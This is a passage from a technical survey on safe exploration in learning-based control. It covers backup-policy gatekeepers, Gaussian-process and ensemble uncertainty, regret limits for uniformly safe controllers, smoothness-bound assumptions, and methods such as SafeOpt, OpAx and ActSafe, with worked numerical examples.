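The racing car's backup plan is to continue at racing speed for a while and then drive slowly along the centre line. Naveed and colleagues assume that the slow driving is safe, but the car has no tube that makes the whole plan safe by construction. Before accepting a pair of policies, the method simulates both 1,000 times. Each simulation uses random disturbances and a friction value drawn evenly from the plausible range, and counts as a failure if the car breaks a constraint or does not reach the centre line in time.

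The method uses the number of failures to calculate an upper confidence limit on the failure probability, and accepts the policy if this limit is below a set tolerance. The calculation allows for up to 64 such tests each time the car replans, so with 95% confidence every accepted policy meets the tolerance. Even a policy with no failures in 1,000 simulations has an upper limit of 0.71%.

In a separate test, the true friction was 0.45 and the plausible range had narrowed to between 0.45 and 0.58. The table shows the policy the car selected under each tolerance and the result over the next eight seconds.

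| Tolerance | Failures in 1,000 simulations | Upper limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 | 0.71% | No violation |
| 5% | 22 | 4.1% | Tyre-force limit broken |
| 10% | 66 | 9.4% | Tyre-force limit broken |

The upper limits apply to friction values spread evenly over the plausible range, but the real car had the lowest friction in that range. If the 22 failures were mostly at the slippery end, a car on such a road would have had a much higher than 4.1% chance of failing. A tube would have ruled out this policy because a tube has to be safe for every plausible friction value, including the lowest. The simulation test also covers only one plan at a time. Over twenty plans with a tolerance of 5% each, the failure probabilities could add up to 100%.

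### Pessimistic about safety, optimistic about information

The gatekeeper doesn't guarantee that the robot will ever learn enough. *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues, 2025) proves such a guarantee for systems whose equations are largely unknown. The paper uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the next state for any state and action, with an error band around each prediction. The band is narrow near existing data and wide elsewhere. The plausible set consists of all dynamics that stay within the bands. It contains the true dynamics with high probability if the designer knows a bound on how irregular the true dynamics can be.

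The controller searches for a policy that satisfies the constraints and ends in a known safe set under every plausible model. Under at least one of those models, the policy must also pass through a state and action where the error band is wide, so an observation there would be informative.

The optimistic prediction may be wrong, and the system may never reach the place where the band is wide. Prajapat and colleagues show that the controller learns something in either case. Suppose that a measurement counts as informative if the band is wider than 0.1, that the noise never exceeds 0.05, and that any gap between the true and the predicted state halves at each step. If the band were no wider than 0.1 anywhere along the true path, the gap could grow by at most 0.15 per step and would never exceed 0.3. Suppose also that the width of the band changes by at most 1 for each unit of distance. The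 controller then aims for a place where the band is at least 0.4 wide, and there are two possibilities:

- The system ends up within 0.3 of that place. The band there is at least 0.1 wide, so the measurement is informative.
- The system ends up further away. The band must then have been wider than 0.1 somewhere along the path, and the controller has collected an informative measurement there.

In the general formula, the controller has to aim for a band of width

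ε_c + L_w·(1 + L + L² + … + L^(H−1))·(ε_c + η).

Here ε_c is the width that counts as informative, η is the noise bound, H is the number of steps, L is the factor by which a gap can grow at each step, and L_w is how fast the band's width changes with distance. The sum of powers of L is at most 2 for L = 0.5. For L = 1.1 and the experiments' horizon of 31 steps, it is about 182, and the same values of ε_c, η and L_w would require a band about 27 wide instead of 0.4. The argument is therefore much weaker for systems in which small differences grow.

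Each plan yields at least one informative measurement, but the total information that measurements can give about a sufficiently smooth function grows more slowly than the number of plans. The search must therefore end after a finite number of plans, and Prajapat and colleagues give a bound on that number. The controller can then certify every policy that is safe by a chosen margin and reachable from its initial safe policies through a continuous series of safe ones. The noise limits how small the margin can be. The system also satisfies its constraints throughout with probability at least 1 − δ.

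Each plan ends in the safe set, and the theory assumes that the controller can safely move between any two states in this set. The next plan can therefore begin wherever the last one ended, without returning the system to its starting point.

Learning everything within reach would be wasteful if the system has a particular task, so Prajapat and colleagues add a second algorithm, SageDynX. It compares the highest reward that any policy could earn under any plausible model with the highest reward that a certifiably safe policy is guaranteed to earn. When the two are close enough, SageDynX stops exploring, because further learning could improve the result only slightly. Until then, it replans after each informative measurement. It always keeps a safe route back to the safe set but does not have to take it.

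The tests of SageDynX used a simulated drone, car and pendulum. The drone had to trace a heart shape and the car had to follow a track. One baseline did no learning, and another explored for 500 steps with the drone and 1,000 with the car before starting the task. Over ten runs per system, SageDynX had about a tenth of the baselines' regret, measured as the distance from the path of a controller that knew the true dynamics. Planning one sequence of inputs for the car took about 32 milliseconds on a laptop processor.

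Prajapat and colleagues observed no constraint violations with the drone or the car, but their software did not do everything the proof requires. It checked each plan against 15 sampled models instead of the whole plausible set, and it omitted the constraint tightening that should make up for the models it did not sample. The results are encouraging for the practical version of the method but do not test the theoretical guarantee. The results also do not show how much of the improvement came from deliberate exploration, because neither baseline learned passively while doing the task.

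### Comparing the guarantees

Earlier methods with strong learning guarantees often work in episodes and need the system to be reset after each one, which operators can rarely do with a plant or vehicle in service. Prajapat and colleagues cite as an example a 2024 method by As and colleagues, which explores cautiously in repeated episodes and then optimises its policy. The table compares this method with the designs above. "Certain" means that the guarantee has no failure probability if its assumptions hold.

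| Design | Safety guarantee | Resets | Learning guarantee | What the designer must supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persistently exciting tube controller (2015) | Certain | No | Estimates converge if the feedback lets the excitation through | A bound on the model error and an initial test sequence |
| Liu and Khosravi's input design | High probability, for the whole run | No | Uncertainty eventually shrinks to zero, with dither | A stable linear system and a correct prior |
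| Gatekeeper, quadrotor version | Certain | No | None | The form of the equations, bounds on constants and disturbances, and an affordable backup |
| Dual-gatekeeper, racing version | High probability, for one plan at a time | No | None | The same kinds of bounds, a probability distribution for the simulations and a safe fallback policy |
| Pessimistic-optimistic exploration | High probability, for the whole run | No | Sufficient learning in finite time | An initial safe set and bounds on noise and irregularity |
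| As and colleagues' episodic method | Weaker than a guarantee for every step | Yes | A nearly optimal policy | A safe starting point |

Without a learning guarantee, a safe design may never test its model. If the gatekeeper rejects every informative trajectory, the robot follows its backup for the whole mission. It stays safe and within budget, but the data it collects may be no more informative than data from the plain policy.

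## What safe probing cannot find out

When a gatekeeper rejects every informative trajectory proposed so far, a better planner may find one that it accepts. But some obstacles remain however good the planner is. The safety constraint may forbid every experiment that would be informative enough. Some safe policies may be reachable only through unsafe ones, so a cautious search never finds them. And the proof that a probe is safe, called its certificate, depends on assumptions that themselves need testing.

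### Evidence has to come before commitment

Many analyses of learning controllers assume that the safe closed loop is persistently exciting. *When Can Safe Controllers Adapt?* (Saligrama, 2026) examines whether the safety constraints allow this at all. The policy must be uniformly safe, meaning that the probability of a violation stays below a tolerance η under every model that is plausible at the start, even as the policy learns and changes its behaviour. Regret compares the policy's reward with that of an oracle, a safe policy that knows the true model.

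Suppose a device is either healthy or worn, and full use of a healthy device would destroy a worn one. Commitment is the first action after which no safe continuation remains under the worn model. The policy must choose this action before seeing its result, so all the evidence for choosing it must come from earlier steps. Saligrama calls this evidence precommitment information and measures it by the largest KL divergence between the two models' records that any uniformly safe policy can build up before that result arrives.

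The lower bound on regret follows in three steps:

1. If the device is worn, commitment leads to a violation, so the policy may commit with a probability of at most η.
2. If the earlier record is almost as likely under one model as under the other, the policy cannot commit much more often when the device is healthy.
3. If the device is healthy, every run without commitment earns less than the oracle does.

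Let I be the precommitment information and G the extra reward that the oracle can earn only by committing. Apart from a small remainder, the regret on a healthy device is then at least

G·(½·e^(−I) − η).

If I stays below a constant while G grows in proportion to the length of the run, so does the regret.

### A device with limited headroom

Saligrama's main example is a device that can take only a limited amount of heating. In each of T rounds, the controller chooses a command u between 0 and 1 and earns a reward of u. The headroom d, which must not fall below zero, changes by

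d(t+1) = d(t) − θ·u(t)²,

and the controller measures θ·u(t) plus Gaussian noise. A healthy device has θ = 0 and a worn one has θ = 1. Each command therefore earns reward, uses up headroom if the device is worn, and gives some evidence of whether it is.

Let the initial headroom be 2 and the noise variance 1. A healthy device can run at full command in every round and earn T over T rounds. On a worn device, the squares of the commands can add up to at most 2. Spreading the commands evenly earns the most within that limit, √(2T), which is about 141 over 10,000 rounds.

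A command of size u provides u²/2 nats of evidence and uses u² of a worn device's headroom. The controller therefore gets half a nat per unit of headroom, whether it uses a few large commands or many small ones. It can collect at most 1 nat before commitment. Waiting doesn't help because a command of zero provides no evidence.

Saligrama sets η to 1/T², so violations have little effect on the expected reward. A policy needs about ln(1/η) = 2·ln T nats to commit reliably on a healthy device but that rarely on a worn one. The table uses the theorem's exact form, which is stricter than the formula above.

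| Rounds | Evidence needed (nats) | Evidence available (nats) | Highest chance of commitment if healthy | Lowest possible regret if healthy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 13.8 | 1 | 9.5% | 860 |
| 10,000 | 18.4 | 1 | 6.8% | 9,200 |
| 1,000,000 | 27.6 | 1 | 4.3% | 956,000 |

A healthy device could have earned one unit per round, so even the best safe policy loses most of the reward. The shrinking tolerance makes the problem worse but doesn't cause it. With a fixed tolerance of 1%, the policy could commit in at most 36% of runs on a healthy device, and its regret over 10,000 rounds would still be at least 6,200.

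The same argument applies to a verifier. If a test wrongly rejects the worn model at most one time in a thousand, it has at most a 22% chance of rejecting that model when the device is healthy, however long the controller operates within the worn budget. The worn model is therefore not falsifiable under the definition used for deployed models.

A better sensor can raise the limit. If the standard deviation of the noise were 0.2 instead of 1, the controller could collect 25 nats before commitment, roughly enough for runs of up to 270,000 rounds. The theorem still applies to longer runs, but many real devices would be replaced or serviced before running that long.

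Saligrama also proves linear regret for a linear system with quadratic costs, in which the controller has two inputs and doesn't know which one uses up a hidden margin. The problem remains with negative inputs if the margin falls with the square of the input, because reversing an input then uses up more margin instead of restoring it. In another version, the useful input may slightly affect the margin. Even if this suspected side effect shrinks as 1/√T, a safe policy can lose almost the whole benefit of using that input because it has to guard against the effect.

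### When safe experiments can be repeated

The headroom example is so unfavourable because the only informative actions use up headroom, which never recovers. If the device instead regained 0.01 units of headroom per round, a cautious policy could collect 0.005 nats per round indefinitely, in addition to the initial 1 nat. In a run of 10,000 rounds, it would need about 3,500 rounds to collect enough evidence to commit. In a run of a million, it would need about 5,300, or 0.5% of the run.

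A different sensor can have the same effect without any recovery. If the sensor measures the remaining headroom, the controller can issue commands that would use up one unit of headroom on a worn device, then stop. The two models then predict levels that differ by 1 for the rest of the run, and each reading adds half a nat of evidence. About 37 readings would be enough for a run of 10,000 rounds.

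Braking is an even more favourable case, because the safe action is also the informative one. In Saligrama's example, a vehicle repeatedly approaches a wall from a distance of 1. Its braking efficiency θ is constant but unknown, between 0.5 and 1.5. At full braking from speed v, it stops within a distance of v²/(2θ), so the highest safe speed is √(2θ). Each time, the vehicle brakes fully, measures its deceleration with noise of standard deviation 0.3, and is then reset to the start.

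The controller calculates a lower confidence limit for θ that holds for the whole run with high probability, and enters at the speed that would be safe if θ equalled that limit. If the true efficiency is 1, a controller that never learns must always enter at a speed of 1, while the oracle enters at 1.41. The learning controller typically reaches about 1.27 after 100 approaches and 1.37 after 1,000. Over 5,000 approaches, its regret is about 190, compared with 2,070 for the controller that never learns. In general, its regret grows at most in proportion to √(T·log T), so the average loss per approach shrinks towards zero.

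This result depends on using the lower limit. A certainty-equivalent controller would instead use the average of its measurements, so it would overestimate θ half the time and hit the wall whenever it did. More measurements would reduce the overshoot but not the chance of a collision on a given approach. After one cautious approach, the chance of at least one collision in the next 100 approaches is about 94%.

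Saligrama's recovery theorem requires a safe experiment that leaves the unknown parameter unchanged and returns the system to a state from which the controller can repeat it. It also requires the loss from caution to shrink as the estimate improves. Safe probes in the running example are also repeatable, since feedback brings the output back towards zero after each one. Real brakes wear a little with every test, and if a test used up much of the pads, the vehicle would have the same problem as the device with limited headroom.

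The recovery theorem applies only to one unknown number for which lower values are always the cautious choice. With several unknowns, each safe policy may provide evidence about some rivals while none provides evidence about all of them. Even plentiful evidence doesn't help if the controller can't safely move from its cautious policy to the one the evidence supports.

Limited evidence can still be useful when there are many possibilities. In another of Saligrama's simulations, a fault at one of eight locations pushes a component towards its limit. The controller can inspect one location per round for 36 rounds, then must decide which locations to protect. Its output is divided by the number it protects. It rules out a location only when the data are a million times more likely without a fault there. On average, 3.6 locations remained, and only 10.6% of runs identified the faulty one. But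 the average reward per round was 0.39, compared with 0.16 for protecting all eight locations and 1 for an oracle.

The remaining option is to relax the safety requirement. Saligrama notes that in a related class of problems, learning can be nearly optimal if a limited total amount of violation is allowed. This may be acceptable if a violation only spoils a batch. Operators could also run a few devices to destruction in a laboratory, if the devices in service are similar enough to them.

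### Safe behaviour on the far side of unsafe behaviour

A safe policy can also be out of reach because all the policies between it and the current one are unsafe. Consider a rotating machine with a resonance, a speed at which it vibrates violently. Let r be the running speed divided by the resonance speed. With little damping, the size of the steady vibration is proportional to

r² / |1 − r²|.

If this quantity must not exceed 3, the machine can safely run at any speed up to 87% of resonance or above 122%. An operator who raises the speed in small steps and lets the vibration settle after each one has to stop at 87%, and so would never find out whether the machine runs better at 150%.

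Prajapat and colleagues point out that the set of safe policies generally consists of disconnected parts, and that a learner that executes only safe policies cannot discover the parts not connected to its initial policies. Their learning guarantee therefore covers only policies connected to the initial ones.

A strict requirement to be able to return can also keep an explorer away from places worth exploring. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (2012) compares explorers in simulated grid worlds. The strictest explorer never moved east, where the exploration bonuses were much higher, but one with a weaker safety requirement did.

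A policy that is unsafe in the long run may be safe for a short time. Turbine operators, for example, pass through a resonance quickly, before the vibration builds up. *GoSafe* (2021) applies this idea to SafeOpt, an algorithm for tuning a controller's settings on a running system. SafeOpt tries only settings that its model certifies as safe in advance, so it cannot leave the region connected to its initial settings. GoSafe can also try settings outside that region because it monitors the system's state during the experiment and switches to a backup policy if necessary. It learns from earlier experiments which backup policies are safe and from which states. The method performed well on a real Furuta pendulum, which a motor balances by turning a horizontal arm.

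A monitor and a backup can make an untested policy safe to try only if the monitor reacts fast enough and the backup works from any state the policy might lead to. They don't help if a single action can do irreversible damage.

A model with only a few parameters can also predict what happens at speeds that were never tested. The operator could work out the resonance speed from vibration data below 87%, and the model would then predict that 150% is safe. But the operator would have to trust the model in a range without any data, and a verifier might want to check whether it is accurate there.

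In the running example, the safe gains form an unbroken range. The loop is stable at every gain between 0 and 2 under model A, and between about 0.17 and 1.5 under model B. Operators could therefore approach the emergency gain of 1.6 in stages. At a gain of 1, the loop is stable under both models, with a factor of 0 under A and −0.25 under B, and a monitor could reject A in about 210 steps if B were true.

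### When the certificate's own assumptions are wrong

*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that nobody can certify a policy as safe without structural assumptions about the unknown dynamics. The designer usually assumes the true model is in the plausible set and the noise stays within a known bound. If these assumptions are wrong, the controller may rule out the true model and become more confident as a result.

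In the running example, the output limits are −4 and 4, and b is between 1 and 1.5. The designer assumes that the noise stays between −1 and 1, but it can reach 1.5 in either direction. Suppose that model B is true, so b = 1.5. From y = 0, the controller applies the supposedly safe probe of 2. The noise happens to be −1.5, so the output is 1.5. The controller concludes that b is at most 1.25.

The plausible set no longer contains the true model, even though no measurement has contradicted the assumptions. The controller will now approve the emergency policy, which is unstable under B. It also raises the largest probe it allows at y = 0 to 2.4, which could push the output to 5.1. An output above 4 would refute the assumptions, but it would also be the violation they were supposed to rule out.

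A smaller probe can reveal the error without breaking the limit. With a probe of 1.2, the plausible set allows outputs up to 2.5, while the true system can reach 3.3, so any output above 2.5 refutes the assumptions. If the real noise is spread evenly over its range, such an output occurs 27% of the time, and ten probes would expose the error with a probability of at least 95%. They would not show whether the noise bound, the range of b or the linear equation was wrong.

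### How smooth is the unknown function?

For the Gaussian-process methods described earlier, the designer must also bound how irregular the unknown function can be. The bound is usually on the function's norm in a reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS), a class of functions determined by the chosen statistical model. Rougher functions have larger norms, and if the assumed bound is too small, the error bands may not contain the true function.

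Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on a randomly generated function with a norm of 10. No run tested an unsafe setting when SafeOpt used the correct norm, but 1,338 runs did when it used a norm of 2.5, although the nominal limit was 1%. A common shortcut, setting the confidence bands at two standard deviations, led to unsafe tests in 2,862 runs. These rates are for a single function, but they show that a nominal 1% failure probability is unreliable if the smoothness bound is wrong.

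Choosing a very large bound doesn't solve the problem. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) tested SafeOpt on a function with a norm of 5. With an assumed norm of 25, SafeOpt explored so cautiously that it didn't find the best setting in the steps available. With an assumed norm of 1, it tested unsafe settings.

Data can refute a bound that is too small. If the measurements contain no noise, one can calculate the norm of the smoothest function that passes through them, and the true norm must be at least as large. But a finite data set can't establish an upper bound, because the function may be much rougher between the measured points or beyond them. *Control of nonlinear systems* (2014) makes the same point about bounds on noise and slope, where one can only check whether the data contradict them.

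Safe data are especially unsuitable for this check. Tokmak and colleagues expect behaviour to be roughest in unsafe areas, and give the example of a system in which each state is the last one multiplied by a. Over 100,000 steps, a deviation of 1 shrinks to about 0.00005 if a = 0.9999 but grows to about 22,000 if a = 1.0001. A controller that tests only stable settings collects no data on how sharply the behaviour changes once a exceeds 1.

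Tokmak and colleagues nevertheless estimate the bound during operation. Their algorithm generates 1,000 random functions that fit the data and chooses a bound near the highest of their norms. In a test with 200 artificial functions, the estimate was too low for only two. The algorithm also improved the controller of a real Furuta pendulum in 30 iterations without an unsafe experiment. The guarantee assumes that the true function's norm comes from the same probability distribution as the norms of the random functions. Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that this amounts to a prior belief about the true function. This new assumption adjusts to the data, but safe data can't establish that it holds beyond the safe region.

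Fiedler and colleagues instead want assumptions that engineers can judge. Their algorithm, LoSBO, bases safety only on a bound E on the noise and a bound L on the slope of the function. If a setting gives a measured performance of y, and performance must not fall below h, then every setting within a distance of

(y − E − h) / L

is safe. The statistical model only chooses among these settings, so an error in it can make the search inefficient but not unsafe.

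Suppose the measured performance y is 3, the noise bound E is 0.5, the safety threshold h is 1 and the assumed slope limit L is 1. LoSBO can then move a distance of up to 1.5. If the real slope can be as steep as 2, that move could reduce the true performance from 2.5 to −0.5. Moving half as far would keep it at 1 or above. Small steps therefore leave a margin for an underestimated slope, but not for a sudden jump.

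Safe probing still needs the slope bound, and Fiedler and colleagues point out that estimating it on the real system requires experiments that must already be safe. In a shorter account, *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025), Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe suggest deriving the bound from physical knowledge or detailed simulations, and leave it to practitioners to judge each case.

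### What can break the circle

The table lists the main assumptions, the evidence that safe operation can provide against them and the errors that it may never reveal.

| Assumption | Safe data that would refute it | Errors that can stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Noise bound | Two readings under identical conditions that differ by more than twice the bound | Larger disturbances that are rare or occur only in untried conditions |
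| Smoothness bound | Neighbouring readings that differ by more than the slope and noise bounds allow | A cliff outside the safe region |
| Model class | A record that no model in the class can explain | Effects that appear only with larger inputs, such as saturation |
| Backup plan | A failed rehearsal that the system survives | Failure from states that the system has not yet visited |

Independent hardware limits help most when a violation would be serious. A pressure relief valve or a mechanical stop doesn't depend on the world model, so it can protect the system even when the plausible set is wrong. This protection also relies on assumptions, but technicians can test a valve on a bench. With such protection, a failed probe might stop production instead of destroying the plant, so operators can test conditions that would otherwise be too dangerous.

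Off-line tests can provide data that safe operation can't. Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler (2026), in *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence*, estimate a function's norm by measuring the function on finer and finer grids. The norm of the smoothest function through the data rises with each refinement, and how the increases shrink indicates where it will level off. If it grows without limit, the measured function lies outside the assumed class.

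Wenzel and colleagues applied this to a controller for a simulated chemical reactor. They then fitted an approximation of the controller to 50 points, and the resulting error bound held at all the points they checked on a 100-by-100 grid. But the method requires noise-free measurements throughout the region, including at any dangerous points, and is practical only for functions of a few variables. It therefore suits a simulator or a controller stored in software better than an operating plant. A bound obtained from a simulator applies to the real system only to the extent that the simulator is accurate.

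Without such access, engineers often multiply the lower bound from the data by a safety factor, as *Inverse Learning-Based Output Feedback Control of Nonlinear Systems with Verifiable Guarantees* (2026) describes. This gives some protection, but the data don't determine how large the factor should be.

Wider model classes reduce the risk that the truth lies outside the plausible set, though they can't include rival models nobody has thought of. They also restrict the probes. In the running example, if b could be as large as 3 instead of 1.5, the largest safe probe starting from y = 0 would fall from 2 to 1. With Gaussian noise, each probe would then provide only a quarter as much evidence.

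The class of plausible systems can also be too wide for any planned experiment to guarantee sufficiently accurate identification. *Experiment Design for Set-membership Identification* (2026) calls an input universal if it gives that guarantee whichever plausible system is true. Whether a universal input exists depends on prior knowledge, so a designer who assumes less about the system may not have one.

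## Probing learned neural world models

A neural world model can have millions of weights, too many for any realistic experiment to determine them all. Users only need to know whether the model's predictions are right, so engineers aim probes at states and actions where those predictions are uncertain.

Some of that uncertainty comes from noise, which more data can't remove. The rest, called epistemic uncertainty, comes from a lack of data, and only this part makes a probe worthwhile.

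### Ensemble disagreement and information gain

A common way to estimate epistemic uncertainty is to train an ensemble, a group of networks that learn the same task from different random starting weights. The ensemble's disagreement at a given state and action is the spread of its members' predictions, for example their standard deviation. Members agree where data are plentiful, because they all have to fit those data, but elsewhere each extrapolates in its own way. Predictions of 1.9, 2 and 2.1 give a disagreement of 0.08, while predictions of 1, 2 and 3 give 0.82. The survey *World Models* (2026) describes disagreement as a proxy for epistemic uncertainty and cites Plan2Explore, a method that rewards an agent for going where disagreement is high.

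Other methods reward expected information gain, as *Learning to See through Action* (2026) notes of an explorer named VIME. Expected information gain is the mutual information between the unknown dynamics and the coming measurements, or the average amount by which those measurements will reduce uncertainty about the dynamics. If the noise is Gaussian with variance σ² and the model's prediction has an epistemic variance of s², one measurement yields

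½·ln(1 + s²/σ²) nats.

With s = 1 and σ = 1, the information gain is 0.35 nats, but with σ = 3 it is 0.05. A noisy place is therefore a poor place to probe, even if the models disagree there. In the earlier dual-control example with one unknown gain, the information gain is half the logarithm of the factor by which an action reduces the belief's variance.

The information rate used so far compares two specified models. Information gain instead averages over all models that have nonzero probability under the current belief, so it doesn't require a specified alternative. But a model with zero probability under that belief adds nothing to the calculated gain.

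### When every member makes the same mistake

An ensemble whose members all have the form y = b·u cannot represent the hidden offset in the earlier system, y = 0.5 + 0.5·u + e. Each member fits its own random resample of 1,000 measurements at inputs near 1, and the estimates of b are all close to 1, with a spread of about 0.03. At an input of 3, the members predict outputs of about 3 with a disagreement of 0.1, but the true average is 2, so the error is ten times the disagreement. The calculated information gain there is only 0.0045 nats, so an explorer that ignores gains below 0.01 nats would not try that input.

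A neural network could represent this offset, but the members of an ensemble can still share errors because they learned from the same data. Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, simulated a car that enters a slippery zone and moves 1.5 times as fast as it did in any of the 1,500 training trajectories. The ensemble's disagreement was no higher inside the zone than outside it, and stayed below the alarm threshold until the car hit an obstacle. After training, disagreement depends only on the networks' inputs, so a change in the world can raise it only by changing those inputs.

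Ensemble members can also share parts of their network. Singh (2026), in *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, examined a published world model of the four-legged robot ANYmal D. Its five members share a trunk that contains 89% of each member's parameters. Disagreement among the members ranked the errors well, with a rank correlation of 0.90 over 100-step forecasts, but greatly understated their size. If the disagreement were a correct standard deviation for Gaussian errors, 68% of the errors would be smaller than it. The actual share was 16% at the first step and 4.6% over 100 steps.

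Part of the problem was that the software fed the ensemble's average prediction back to every member. When Singh let each member continue from its own predictions, the share over 100 steps rose to 33%. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026), which covers the same robot model, notes that members with a shared trunk are known to understate disagreement. But separate networks helped only a little in Singh's retrained models, where three fully separate networks reached 48% on unseen data, compared with 42% for five with a shared trunk.

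A controller needs only the ranking to choose where to probe, but it also needs the size of the possible error to decide whether a probe is safe. Singh tried to correct the estimated size with a separate multiplier for each forecast length. On the published model, this brought the share of errors within one standard deviation close to 68%, but large errors remained too common, and results on unseen episodes were mixed. All the data came from ten 20-second recordings of one robot with one gait, and Singh did not train a policy to see how much the errors matter.

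Better average predictions don't guarantee better decisions. *Learning from World Feedback* (2026) compared an ensemble of three networks with a single learned model on a simulated navigation task. The ensemble had a lower prediction error (0.90 against 1.47), but with the same planner, the robot collided in 38% of episodes using the ensemble and 14% using the single model.

### Optimistic active exploration

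*Optimistic Active Exploration of Dynamical Systems* (Sukhija, Treven and colleagues, 2023) introduces OpAx, an exploration method based on information gain. Before each episode, OpAx searches for the policy that maximizes the sum of ½·ln(1 + s²/σ²) over all steps and state variables. This sum is an upper bound on the information the episode can provide, because measurements along a path are partly redundant.

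To plan such an episode, OpAx has to predict where each policy will lead, but the dynamics are still unknown. It therefore plans optimistically, assuming at every step that the system will reach whichever next state within the model's error band is expected to yield the most information. OpAx then runs the policy on the system, refits the model and plans again.

Sukhija and colleagues prove that, for Gaussian processes with suitable smoothness, the model's uncertainty shrinks to zero at every state and action the system can reach. They have no such proof for neural ensembles. Their more general analysis assumes that the model's error bands are correct, but Singh's measurements show that these bands can be far from correct.

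All the experiments were simulations, ranging from a pendulum to a robot arm with four movable blocks and a 58-dimensional state. Each method explored without a task, and the researchers then used its model to plan for several tasks. Methods that sought uncertainty did much better than random actions, which never solved a task in which a car must climb a hill. OpAx also matched a method trained for one task, and did much better than it on new tasks, such as making a simulated cheetah run backwards. The single-task method had explored only the states its task required, much as a deployed policy does.

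Optimism made little difference with neural ensembles. Uncertainty fell only slightly faster than with a planner that used the average prediction. The uncertainty estimate came from the ensemble, so it could fall even if the models shared the same errors. Success on new tasks is better evidence because it depends on how the simulated system actually behaves.

### ActSafe and its safety budget

OpAx has no safety constraint. *ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) adds one. Each unsafe event in an episode adds a set amount to a total, for example 1 per collision, and the expected total must stay within a set limit. ActSafe starts from policies known to be safe. It runs the most informative policy whose expected total stays within the limit under every plausible model. As uncertainty falls, more policies qualify. After a fixed number of episodes, ActSafe stops rewarding exploration and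 pursues the task, still within the limit.

As and colleagues prove that, for Gaussian processes, with high probability every episode's expected cost stays within the budget. A single episode's actual cost may still exceed it. In two small simulated tasks, ActSafe incurred no cost while exploring for ten episodes, whereas a version that relied on the average prediction did incur cost.

For tasks with camera images, ActSafe uses an ensemble of neural world models. It can no longer check every plausible model, so it adds λ times the ensemble's disagreement to the predicted cost of each step. The explorer seeks out steps where the models disagree, but that disagreement also counts against its cost budget. Suppose a policy has a predicted cost of 15, disagreement adds 5 and the budget is 25. ActSafe accepts the policy. If the disagreement understates the error eightfold, as it did at the first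 step in Singh's robot model, the addition should have been 40 and ActSafe should have rejected the policy. As and colleagues tune λ. A larger λ can compensate if disagreement understates the error by the same factor everywhere, but not if the understatement is worse in unfamiliar places.

In the simulated image tasks, each episode had 1,000 steps and a budget of 25, and training lasted 5 million steps. ActSafe violated the constraint much less than three other methods and earned slightly less reward than the best of them. However, the first 200,000 steps, or 200 full episodes, were a warm-up with no penalty for unsafe behaviour. For a real machine, this warm-up would have to take place in a simulator or a supervised test area.

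As and colleagues also tested starting exploration in a simulator. The agent explored one simulated world for 300,000 steps, then continued in another with different motor gearing and floor damping. After the switch, it was consistently safe only when it used both the disagreement penalty and an optimiser designed to respect the constraint. The penalty sometimes reduced task performance.

A safety constraint can speed up exploration. In a task where a cart swings up a pole, ActSafe learned enough in 1 million steps, while OpAx, which has no safety constraint, needed 1.25 million. ActSafe reached the rewarding states sooner because it had a smaller region to explore.

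### Learning with resets

A control that fails in one run out of ten usually looks fine when tried once, so an operator has to repeat the run from the same starting conditions to estimate how often it fails. The method in *Safely Learning Controlled Stochastic Dynamics* (Brogat-Motte, Rudi and Bonalli, 2025) relies on resetting the system in this way. It uses kernel regression, a relative of Gaussian processes, instead of a neural network, and assumes that the system's behaviour varies smoothly.

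The method learns three things about each control: how the state will be distributed over time, how likely it is to be in the safe region, and how likely the run is to end where a reset is possible. Starting from at least one control known to meet both requirements, it repeats this cycle:

1. Among the controls whose lower confidence limits for safety and reset are high enough, choose the one with the most uncertain outcome.
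2. Run it many times from the same starting conditions and estimate the three quantities.
3. Update the predictions for all controls, including untried ones, and stop when no permitted control is too uncertain.

With high probability, every control it runs meets the chosen safety level. This level applies to each moment separately, so the chance of leaving the safe region at some point during a run can exceed the tolerance. The amount of data needed may also be very large. For sufficiently smooth systems, the theorem's upper bound on the number of cycles grows as 1/η³, where η is the permitted uncertainty, and the number of runs required per cycle is proportional to the cube of the number of cycles. By these bounds, halving η could take 8 times as many cycles and 4,096 times as many runs in total.

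Brogat-Motte and colleagues simulated a vehicle on a plane with a patch of strong random disturbance. After 1,000 cycles, they compared the predicted and true safety probabilities of randomly chosen controls.

| Permitted chance of being unsafe, and of failing to reset | Mean squared error of the safety prediction |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.70 |
| 30% | 0.52 |
| 50% | 0.37 |
| No limit | 0.0023 |

Most of the large errors are probably on the cautious side, because this kind of regression predicts a probability near zero for controls far from any data. The strict explorer stayed safe but learned little about most possible controls.

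Resets are practical for many drones and driving robots, at least during training. Operators can often reset a batch chemical reactor only before irreversible reactions begin. Exploration with Gaussian processes can work without resets, as in the method by Prajapat and colleagues described earlier.

### Experiments on real robots

Most exploration of this kind still happens in simulators. *PlayWorld* (2026) attributes this to the difficulty of collecting enough varied data on hardware, and presents a system in which real robots gather exploratory data on a large scale. It also notes that models trained on manually collected or recorded runs can be biased towards narrow behaviour and predict the effects of other actions badly.

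*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* tested safe exploration in simulation and on a real robot. Its algorithm, which has a version for neural ensembles, enforces the constraints under a limited number of sampled models at once. Such methods need a safe starting policy, which can come from a simulator or from recorded data, as in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026).

In *SEVI* (2026), a robot learns while it works on a task such as removing blocks from a stack. If a proposed action could topple the stack, a recovery policy first moves the robot to a safer position. The system uses both predicted risk and epistemic uncertainty to decide when to switch to the recovery policy.

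*EMPIRIC* (2026) describes an agent that designs its own experiments and writes its world model as a simulator program. In one task on a real robot, the agent had to land a green domino in a marked area using a fan. The fan couldn't move that domino, so the agent stood another one upwind to knock it into place. In another task, the agent had to release balloons so that a box would float at a certain height. The full agent succeeded in all five runs, compared with three of five without explicit uncertainty and two of five without the step that fits the program's parameters. In all five failures, balloons burst at the ceiling, which the agent could not undo. The samples are tiny, but the results are consistent with the idea that uncertainty matters most before irreversible actions.

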